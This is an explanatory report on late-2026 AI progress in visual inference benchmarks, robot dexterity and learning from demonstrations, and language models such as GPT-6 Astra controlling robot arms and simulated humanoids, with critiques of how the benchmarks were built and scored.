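Later in October, Scale Labs, which keeps the test's leaderboard, ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4%. Its lead over GPT-6 Astra is well within the margin of error of about four points. These scores do not include the strongest models of early December, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

To check that the models needed the pictures, Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra the questions alone. It scored 6.6%, and most of its correct answers were to questions with two possible answers. They had told it not to guess if it lacked information. A model that guessed freely would probably do somewhat better, but not well enough to explain a score above 50%.

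### Misreading or failing to infer?

Although the test was meant to measure inference, models gave many of their wrong answers because they misread the scene. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 classify 8,573 wrong answers by their main cause. It attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as which way a person was facing or whether a gap was wide enough. Another 41% came from missing or misinterpreting what the scene implied, and only 5% from faulty reasoning from the right facts. Claude saw the question, the correct answer and the model's answer but not the picture, so it could not always tell whether a model had misread the scene or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

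Better evidence comes from letting models examine the images more closely. Guo and colleagues ran four models on up to 388 of the tasks inside coding tools, where they could crop, enlarge and brighten pictures or extract more frames from a video. With Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. With OpenAI's Codex, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.4% to 59.3%. These gains suggest that the models had trouble seeing the details as well as inferring what they implied.

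On the rugby question, Opus 5 took 121 steps. It extracted the same few seconds of the clip at one, two and then eight frames a second, enlarged the celebrating players, and changed its answer to the team in white. On another question, GPT-6 Astra had to say why a man in a 20-minute silent film walks over to a couple. It first answered that the woman was looking at him through her opera glasses. With Codex, it found the right ten seconds, enlarged the picture and saw that she had dropped her handkerchief.

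Looking again hardly helped the models judge depth. Their most common depth error was the one in the Wal-Mart example, where a model assumes that two things that overlap in the picture are also aligned in space. The four models made 102 such errors without tools and 101 with them. One question asks where a light bulb would land if it fell from the ceiling near a bald man. Without tools, Opus 5 correctly said "behind him" on all three attempts. With tools, it measured the bulb's position to within a pixel, drew a vertical line down the photograph and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It had noted that the bulb might hang behind him, but it apparently relied on the line instead.

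Guo and colleagues are right that zooming in can't recover depth that a flat picture has lost, but this doesn't fully explain the failures. People saw the same flat pictures and got 94.9% of the questions about space and physics right. The pictures often contain clues to depth. In the light-bulb photograph, the bulb lights the top of the man's head but not his face, so it must be behind him. Opus 5 also examined the lighting but misread it.

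Extra reasoning helped more here than on Google's exam, at least for some models. Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved GPT-6 Astra's score by 8 to 16 points, depending on the category, with the largest gain on social questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained much less, and its score on abstract questions fell by a point. It takes several steps of reasoning to work out why a man has stopped chasing a bus, and a language model can do these well once it has read the scene correctly. GPT-6 Astra also did better on the video tasks with more frames, scoring 33.8% with ten per clip and 51.7% with up to 500.

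### Objections to the two exams

Because Google's researchers picked questions that models had failed, the exam can't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use. A random sample of simple questions would surely give higher scores. The selection is also unfair to the models the researchers used to choose the questions, but 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting them. These newer models still had trouble with many of the same pictures, which suggests that the weaknesses are common to several generations. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* avoids most of this selection problem because its stated rules for accepting questions did not require any model to fail.

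Disputable answers are a bigger problem in that test. One question is what caused the pile of broken objects in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra suggested an earthquake, but the required answer is that the picture doesn't show the cause, which is odd for a test meant to reward inference. Another question is what would need to happen for a robot lying upside down in a photograph to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program for its motors, which is true, but the required answer is that somebody must turn it over.

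The worst example may be a question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf, in front of a light blue one and before the separator. The paper's answer is yes, if somebody pushes the other books upright to make room. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives a different reason, that the books would fit in the existing gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 answered on every attempt that there was too little space. A person who took the question literally might give the same answer.

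Guo and colleagues report that when several models fail a task, they mostly fail it for the same reason, which they take as a sign of a shared weakness. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern. But correcting a task's key could at most change the model's answer from wrong to right and people's from right to wrong, so about one key in five would have to be wrong in this way to account for the whole 39.5-point gap between them. That seems very unlikely after three rounds of review, though a smaller number of wrong keys could easily be exaggerating the gap.

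Twenty people is a small sample, but they answered all 522 tasks, so chance alone would move their score by only two or three points. A more serious problem is that they were annotators who do this kind of work, so they may not be typical. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group doesn't make its reading of somebody's feelings universally correct. This matters most for the social questions, where models did worst, because people in another country might disagree about who in a meeting is paying the least attention.

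Elorian, which published the test with the data company Scale AI, also has a commercial interest in the result, because it builds visual models and benefits if people believe that general models are bad at vision. The marking seems fair, though. When models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each marked the same answers from five models, they agreed at least 96% of the time on whether an answer passed and ranked the five in the same order. But all three used the same answer key, so their agreement isn't evidence that the key was right. Google's exam has a similar conflict of interest, since a Gemini model did the marking, but OpenAI's models took the top two places.

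### How fast the scores are rising

Even if the gap of October 2026 was real, it may not last. On *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, two companies each gained about 15 points from a single new version. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.6%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. On Google's exam, GPT-5.6 Sol had a family pass^4 of 54.2% and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the models used to choose the questions, so this comparison is fairer than one with GPT-5.5.

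A more practical test shows the same trend. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best model in November 2025 could find the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled IKEA furniture 28% of the time, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could find it about 80% of the time. The task requires a model to work out a three-dimensional structure from one photograph and notice, for example, that a bracket faces the wrong way. GPT-6 Astra was still too slow to guide someone during assembly.

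A model has caught up with people on one spatial task. Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* describes a test where an AI agent examines about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws its floor plan. The agent does this for 50 apartments and can keep notes from one to the next. A program then compares each plan with the real one, mainly by checking which rooms connect to which. For example, if a hall leads to a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, a plan that puts the bathroom behind the bedroom gets one of the three connections wrong. Random plans score 0 on average, and a perfect plan scores 1. Andon Labs, the company that created the test, lists Gemini 4 Carbon level with the human baseline at 0.586 on its leaderboard, *Blueprint-Bench 2*. On an earlier version of the test, most models did no better than random.

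This result is hard to interpret. People did only some of the apartments, and their score of 0.586 shows that they found the task difficult too. Most people have less practice at drawing a plan from photographs than at judging whether a falling letter would hit a sign. The scoring also ignores much that people would notice. It gives full marks to a mirror image of the correct plan and disregards the exact shape of the rooms.

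Still, the agent has to match doors and furniture between photographs to work out how the rooms fit together, so it must understand a good deal about space. It can also use a second photograph from another angle to check whether two things are really aligned or only overlap in the picture, which models could not do on the Wal-Mart question. Some failures on single pictures may therefore matter less to a robot, which can move its camera.

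## Robots trained on demonstrations

Picking up a cup is harder for a robot than locating it, because the robot has to apply forces that a camera doesn't show. By 2026 the leading companies mostly trained robots to handle objects using recordings of people's demonstrations. In September some of these robots did housework in homes they had never entered, but failed nearly half the time.

### Why contact is difficult

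Robot arms usually follow a series of target positions. In open air an error of half a centimetre rarely matters, but once the hand touches something, the error becomes a force. Engineers can control that force by making the arm behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached:

*F* = *k*(*x*\* − *x*) − *bv*

Here *x*\* is the target position, *x* is the actual position, *v* is the hand's speed, *k* is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and *b* is the strength of the shock absorber. Suppose the target lies 5 mm inside a table because the robot has misjudged the table's height. With a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre, the resting hand presses with 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 2.5 kg bag of flour. With a stiffness of 200, it presses with only 1 newton.

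Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains that for a robot to write on a whiteboard, engineers make the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface, so the pen presses lightly but still follows the letters. Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years, but the method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, its surroundings and the task.

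A camera also can't measure friction. To hold a 300-gram glass between two fingertips, each finger must press with at least *mg*/(2*μ*), where *mg* is the glass's weight (2.9 newtons) and *μ* is the friction coefficient. Each finger needs 2.9 newtons if *μ* is 0.5, but 7.4 newtons if the glass is wet and *μ* drops to 0.2. A robot could always squeeze hard enough for a wet glass, but the same grip could break an egg.

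Soft objects also change shape when the robot touches them. In his autumn 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that a wooden block lies on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways.

Delay makes all this worse. If a hand moves at half a metre per second and the robot takes a tenth of a second to react, the hand travels 5 cm before it can respond to a slip. *Helix*, a model from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, deals with this by using two networks. A slow one interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast one adjusts the movement 200 times a second.

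People can feel an object begin to slip. According to research that Brooks cites, the hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, and many of these grippers have no sense of touch.

Robots can partly compensate by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely only at low speed. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas handles car parts very slowly but moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor.

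### Why simulation works better for legs than for fingers

Robots improved greatly at walking once they could practise in simulation. A neural network controls a simulated body, and reinforcement learning makes the network more likely to repeat movements that keep the body balanced and moving as instructed. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training a controller for balance and movement in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. If each ran at normal speed, one hour would provide about 23 years of practice.

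No simulation matches reality exactly, so developers randomly vary simulated conditions such as friction, limb weight and motor strength, a technique called domain randomisation. A network that can make a robot walk under all these conditions has a good chance of doing so in the real world. Figure moved its controller directly from simulation to real robots.

Better motors helped too. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed electric motors that give way under an unexpected impact. Kim told Quanta Magazine that a robot with conventional motors breaks when a learned movement goes wrong. The current in the newer motors shows how much force they are applying, so they also work as force sensors.

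Simulation has been less successful for handling objects. *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), explains that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. It also says that navigation involves no contact forces. That is true of a drone, but a walking robot depends on the force between its feet and the floor. Walking still involves easier contact than handling objects does, because most floors are hard, a foot touches them in a few simple patches, and a robot can often correct a bad step with the next one.

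Random variation is also less useful for fingers. If friction in the simulation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a walking robot may find a cautious gait that works throughout. A hand holding the 300-gram glass needs between 1.8 and 7.4 newtons per finger, depending on the friction. It can always use 7.4 newtons, but that much force could crush a paper cup. To choose the right force for each object, the hand has to sense when something is slipping, and the simulator has to reproduce that slip accurately.

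Even walking was still a problem for robots in early 2026. In March, Quanta Magazine asked two leading roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, answered "Not reliably." Scott Kuindersma, who had recently left Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved either. Their robots can probably manage a particular staircase or door, but stairs and doors vary, and a robot also has to handle a door while moving. It can lose its balance if it pulls too hard.

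### From demonstrations to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Unlike general language models such as GPT-6 Astra, which developers have also tried on robot arms, a VLA learns from recordings of robots at work.

Google introduced the term in July 2023 with a model called RT-2. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how workers collected its training data by remotely controlling 13 robots in three test kitchens. Over 17 months they recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations, or about 19 per robot per day, of tasks such as opening a drawer and putting something in it.

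RT-2 converted a camera image and an instruction into numbers that controlled a robot's gripper. In Lee's example, 128, 91 and 241 specify where the gripper should go, 5, 101 and 127 its angle, and 217 how far it should open. The robot then moved a few inches, took a new picture and ran the model again, repeating this dozens of times for one task. In a test with three photographs of celebrities, the robot moved a Coke can to the one of Taylor Swift. No demonstration had included her, but the model had learned what she looked like from the web.

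Several members of Google's robotics staff left to found Physical Intelligence, whose models show how the method has developed. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with about 5 billion weights. Most of them belong to Google's vision-language model, Gemma 3, and 860 million form an "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movements.

During pretraining, the model sees recent camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, *o*, along with the instruction and other labels, *C*. It also sees *a*, the short sequence of movements that came next in the recording. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the average value of:

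log *P*(*a* | *o*, *C*)

In other words, the model learns to make the recorded movements more probable in the situation where they occurred.

The action expert uses a technique called flow matching, which avoids predicting a single average movement. Suppose half the demonstrators reach around a jug 10 cm to the left, and half go 10 cm to the right. If a model predicts one offset *p* and training penalises the squared error, the average penalty is ((*p* − 10)² + (*p* + 10)²)/2 = *p*² + 100. This is lowest when *p* is 0, which sends the hand straight into the jug. Flow matching instead starts with a random movement and changes it in small steps until it resembles a demonstrated one. A start at −3 might end at −10, and a start at 4 might end at 10.

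The model predicts a short sequence of movements, or chunk, because it is too slow to calculate each movement separately. The robot often carries out only part of a chunk before the model predicts the next one from new images. Suppose a chunk lasts one second and the robot uses the first half. If a cup slips just after the camera takes the images for that chunk, the robot may continue with the old plan for half a second. Shorter chunks allow faster reactions but leave less time for computation.

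The action expert takes the vision-language model's internal signals as input, but its errors don't change that model's weights. The vision-language model instead learns by predicting the movements as tokens. This probably helps protect what it has already learned about words and pictures from the kind of interference that occurs when a network learns a new fact.

Earlier models in the series received only a short description of the task. For π0.7, Physical Intelligence added labels for how long a recording lasted, how well the robot did on a scale from 1 to 5, and where it made mistakes. The model can learn from clumsy or failed attempts without copying them, because the user asks for speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. The training data also include videos of people, data from the web and recordings from many kinds of robot. A separate network can generate an image of how the scene should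 look after the next step, which gives the robot more detail than an instruction like "open the fridge door".

### What π0.7 could do in April 2026

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports a test of whether the model could combine old skills in new ways, as a child does with a new verb. The company asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which it had collected no demonstrations. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained a higher-level model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task by itself, with no further remote control.

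This is a striking case of learning from instruction, though the air fryer was not completely new. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related data from an outside collection. Pretraining on web data probably supplied more knowledge of what the appliance was for.

In another test, the model folded laundry with two heavy industrial arms, although it had no recordings of those arms handling laundry. It succeeded about as often as experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control practice, but the arms were awkward and unfamiliar to them, so the result doesn't mean that the robot folded as well as a person can by hand.

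π0.7 was still the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's list of releases in October 2026. That month the company began letting customers fine-tune its latest models on their own robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the usual process. Customers record demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. A company called Almond spent four days on this before its robot could smooth the edges of spacers, small parts used in building the same kind of robot. That is quick by industrial standards, but a person could learn the job from far fewer examples.

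### Epoch AI's five levels

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks in February 2026, using whichever robot did each one best, and gave each task one of five ratings.

| Level | What robots had shown | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills, under severe constraints | Inserting small objects, connecting cables inside a PC, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
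| Validated in lab | Most of the task, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Warehouse picking, underwater inspection |

In warehouse picking, a robot moves items as different as books and bags of sweets without damaging them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's Vulcan, one of their examples, calls a person when it can't handle an item.

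In an unedited one-hour video, Figure's humanoid sorted packages at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. That accuracy means 50 mistakes per 1,000 packages, compared with ten at 99% and one at 99.9%. Both reliability figures are rough, since one comes from interviews and the other from Figure's own demonstration.

Robots were less advanced at inserting small objects. They had put earphones in their case and turned a key in a lock, but researchers mostly hadn't shown that they could do the same with other cases or locks. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, and in 40% of attempts at a messier version with 3,000 demonstrations.

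The closest example for furniture was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position while a person did all the screwing. It handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. The requirement was much harder, since a robot had to use tools and many different parts to assemble a piece of furniture it had not trained on.

### New objects are the main obstacle

Rivière and Denain identify robots' difficulty in transferring skills to new objects, places and tasks as the main obstacle to wider use. Speed matters less, because a robot can work for 20 hours a day or fold laundry while its owner is out. Transfer matters more in homes, where people buy new pans and leave them in unexpected places, than in warehouses, where operators can arrange the shelves to suit a robot.

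Folding shows the difference. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help, and the company's robots also folded over 200,000 towels for commercial customers. Napkins and towels are nearly uniform, but clothes vary more. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, but only 75% on harder clothes such as jeans. The company's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation, rather than agility or dexterity, the biggest challenge in robotics.

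A new object can require a different movement. For example, a pan with a differently shaped handle needs a different grip, which changes where the forces act and how the pan turns in the hand. Repeating the old movement can fail even if the robot has recognised the handle. By contrast, a vision model can label both objects "pan" without working out how to lift either.

Pretraining on many tasks helps. In 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute compared a model that was pretrained and then fine-tuned with models trained for single tasks. Rivière and Denain report that the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

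Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares models with and without earlier robot training on everyday chores. The chores came from Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics" and included turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and passing through a door that closes by itself. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a robot model on each task it attempted, usually with less than nine hours of recordings. On average, the robots succeeded 52% of the time and made 72% progress, measured by steps completed or in other ways. A vision-language model fine-tuned without the earlier robot training never succeeded, and its average progress was 9%.

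The result shows that the company's robots could do surprisingly delicate work by December 2025. It is little evidence that they could transfer skills to new tasks, because they had practised these ones. They also couldn't attempt every task as specified. Their gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and they needed a tool to peel an orange.

In September 2026, Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes where they had not been before, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report, gives the totals as 237 successes in 420 trials.

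To tidy a living room successfully, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and any intervention by a person for safety counted as a failure. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* explains that the robots had trained on all three tasks in other places, so "zero-shot" referred to the homes and objects. The results come from Figure itself, but the large difference between the two models is good evidence that recordings of people can help robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

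### Learning from eight demonstrations

A robot that understood what turning a tap and turning a coffee-machine knob have in common should need only a few demonstrations to turn a dishwasher knob. In *Evo-DexBench*, Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated human-like hands. They divided 30 tasks into six families, each with four practice tasks and one new task. A model received 50 demonstrations of each practice task and eight of the new one, then attempted every task 100 times.

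The best of six models was π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, which succeeded 24.4% of the time overall. No model averaged more than 15% on the new tasks. The models often made progress on tasks with several steps but rarely finished them. In the family of tasks that involved arranging objects in a particular way, all six scored 0% on the new task.

Practice on related tasks did help π0.5, most of all when the tasks involved the same kind of movement. With eight demonstrations of turning the dishwasher knob and nothing else from the benchmark, the model succeeded 36% of the time. Adding demonstrations of other turning tasks raised this to 46%, and adding button-pressing tasks raised it to 40%. Adding tasks in which the robot fetched or stored things lowered it to 32%.

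Across five of the new tasks, eight demonstrations plus related practice gave results between those of 16 and 32 demonstrations alone. The related practice therefore had roughly the same effect as 8 to 24 extra demonstrations, but the absolute scores remained low.

The order of training also mattered. When π0.5 trained first on the turning tasks and then on the dishwasher knob, it succeeded 8% of the time, far worse than without the turning tasks. Switching to the knob earlier raised this to 22%, and mixing both kinds of demonstration throughout gave the 46%. Forgetting the older tasks can't be the whole explanation, because the test was on the newest one. Long training on the turning tasks may have left the model with habits that eight demonstrations couldn't correct.

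These figures probably understate what the best robots could do in late 2026. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and Physical Intelligence's demonstrations mostly use simple grippers, not hands with many joints. Cheng and colleagues also tested only methods that change the model's weights. They didn't try giving a model the eight demonstrations as input, which would be closer to how Astra learned games.

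### Can video teach touch?

Brooks thinks more demonstrations of the usual kind won't produce human dexterity. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a form that kept what people need. Speech recognition, for example, divides sound into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. If a listener can understand the compressed sound, it still contains the words. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, send it to someone else and play it back.

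A video shows where fingers move but not how hard they press. Brooks illustrates why this missing information matters with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, though she could still see the match and feel forces elsewhere in her hand and arm.

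Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most systems learn which action to take for each set of sensor readings, while he suggests that people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. π0.7 has a plan of sorts, in the form of instructions and pictures for the next step. But its sensors provide only camera images and joint positions, so it can't directly measure what its fingers are touching.

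Holson, who works closely with Brooks at the robotics company Robust.AI, changed his mind about part of this. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says he had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. When he visited Physical Intelligence, he learned that its robots did both using vision alone, given more demonstrations. He concluded he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do.

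Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that blaming the hardware is an excuse, because today's robot bodies are extremely capable when a person controls them remotely. To improve how robots learn, he favours collecting much more data and training larger models. If an operator can insert a key by watching a screen, the images must contain enough information for that task, even if touch would make it easier.

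This is good evidence against the claim that vision can't teach dexterity at all, but it doesn't show that vision is enough for everything people do with their hands. A model that copies an operator also copies the operator's limitations, including slow and cautious movements. The woman with numb fingertips eventually lit the match, and Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.

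More human video may still help with unfamiliar places and objects. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that adding it roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results on some tests of generalisation. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered rooms from video alone. But navigating a room requires much less information about force than opening a jar.

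Some people who build these systems accept much of Brooks's point about touch. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that even an internet-sized collection of movement data would very likely need something extra, since people feel resistance when they open a bottle. Kuindersma said useful humanoids will have to treat force as central to control. Figure, which Brooks had criticised for relying on video, added touch sensors to the fingertips of its newer robots and feeds their readings to Helix 02.

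Cheng and colleagues found some direct evidence that touch helps by training versions of a model called KineDex with and without it. Touch improved success or partial progress on most of the 30 tasks, with average gains in five of the six task families. The simulated hand had 123 touch sensors, far fewer than a human hand, so a robot may not need to match human skin to benefit.

Roboticists still disagree about how to use that information. Agrawal is trying to teach robots to yield to contact during simulated practice. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks VLAs are the wrong design and wants models that learn about force and acceleration from the start. Tedrake's approach has the best results so far, but mostly on tasks where a robot can go slowly and try again.

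## General language models controlling robots

Until September 2026, general language models mostly planned what a robot should do and left the movements to other software. In Google's SayCan, an early example from April 2022, the language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but a separate program had to pick up the rag. In tests Anthropic had published by August 2026, the leading general models still couldn't control a humanoid without a controller trained for it, though on a good run one model could take a plate from a counter and set it on a stove.

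OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and got a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries. Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, ahead of dedicated robot models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Other leading language models had succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials there, according to an early evaluation cited by Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*

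In one demonstration, a robot arm controlled by Astra appeared to show one-shot learning. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, filmed a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and that the arm copied the task on its first attempt. The larger tests give a better idea of Astra's reliability.

### From camera image to movement

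The model receives camera images and measurements of the robot's position, chooses a movement, and writes a command or a short program. The harness carries it out and sends back new images. The model then checks what happened and chooses the next movement.

In the RoboDojo tests by Cai and colleagues, a team led by the Chinese company SenseTime, Astra received images from one camera on the robot's head and one on each wrist. For each arm, it wrote three coordinates for where the gripper should go, four numbers for its angle, and whether to open or close it. Ordinary software then calculated the joint angles that would put the gripper there. Each command could move the gripper at most 5 cm, so reaching a cup 12 cm away took at least three commands. If the gripper closed beside the cup, Astra could detect this from the next images and try again.

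The form of the commands made a large difference. Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time when it chose gripper positions, 9.7% when it set joint angles, and 18.1% when it gave a direction and a distance. Presumably its training text contains far more about moving things left or up than about joint angles. Planning four movements at a time without looking in between lowered its success rate to 11.4%, but letting it choose between one and four raised it to 20.0%.

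Astra can also supervise a dedicated model. After fine-tuning on RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded there 6.9% of the time on its own. It did no better when Astra set the goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked (5.8%). When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time, and could change or reject them, the two succeeded 25.8% of the time, more than either did alone. Giving Astra demonstrations to study raised this to 54.2%, but used nearly seven times as many tokens.

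### Results on real arms and a simulated humanoid

In early tests on real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra was much better at picking things up than at fitting them together. In tests by Robocurve, which Y Combinator describes as a start-up offering independent robot benchmarking, Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子* (母, 2026) reports similar results from Xu Huazhe, the founder of a Chinese robotics company. In Xu's tests, Astra could pick up a chopstick, turn it and hand it over, but couldn't push an object with it, stack boxes or fold clothes.

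*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 90% of the time on an object-selection test when it chose movements from the images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When Astra could only pick from a list of preset motions described in words, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on seeing the scene and adjusting each movement. Toropov works for Toloka, which sells training data but has no obvious reason to favour one of these methods.

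The best evidence of progress since September comes from Ember-0, a test by the robot infrastructure company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a real two-armed robot, such as tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, or pulling a towel to bring a soft toy within reach. XDOF runs each task 30 times, using six identical stations, and people record failed grasps and collisions. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) gives the average success rate as 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17. With 480 trials, chance would typically move either figure by only about two points. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt, after earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

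Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests learning from practice more directly. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practises each of ten tasks five times, in a different scene each time, and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each one with a fresh copy of those files. The scenes differ in their rooms, lighting and details such as the melody to play on a toy piano.

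GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, but its score was higher, at 71.0, because the test gives credit for partial progress. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and scored 57.5. Five practice runs and some notes were enough for Astra to succeed in every attempt at playing the piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. The same preparation was nearly useless for some other skills. Across 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

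The hardest tasks on real robots remain mostly unsolved. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, the real-robot version of RoboDojo. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in tokens. These figures apparently include the failed attempts. If so, with nine failures for every success, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50.

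Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on November 28, uses workplace tasks instead of laboratory ones. Its first ten scenes include making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. Fable and Astra both appear to have scored zero, according to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). This is weak evidence of how far the models have to go, because zero out of ten tasks could mean anything from near misses to no progress, and the organisers were still inviting others to help build the exam.

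### Nearly perfect scores in simulation

Cai and colleagues wanted to find out how much GPT-6 Astra could do under generous conditions. On most of their 12 simulated benchmarks, they let Astra prepare for each test by studying the demonstrations that developers normally use to train dedicated models. Astra put together a package of instructions, example movements, pictures, small programs and ways to recover from mistakes for its own use. On four tasks for a simulated humanoid, this large-scale form of in-context learning raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%.

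They also let Astra take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The table shows some of the results.

| Simulated benchmark | Best published result | Astra, usual limit | Astra, up to 10 times the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long++ (moving objects in a set order) | 82.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| LIBERO-Ultra-Long (chains of 9 to 16 skills) | 44.0% | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| DexJoCo (robot hands with fingers) | 40.3% | 78.2% | 87.3% |
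| RoboDojo (two arms) | 31.4% | 27.6% | 81.9% |
| Bench2Dex (two hands with fingers) | 25.5% | 25.6% | 61.5% |
| RoboLab (no demonstrations available) | 42.9% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| LHPR-VLN (long navigation tasks) | 5.3% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The published results used the usual step limit, so the fair comparison is with the middle column. In that column, Astra was far ahead on some benchmarks but no better on RoboDojo or Bench2Dex. It scored high on those two only with extra steps, which the dedicated models didn't get. Extra steps might help a dedicated model less, because it can't diagnose a mistake as Astra can, but the comparison doesn't test this.

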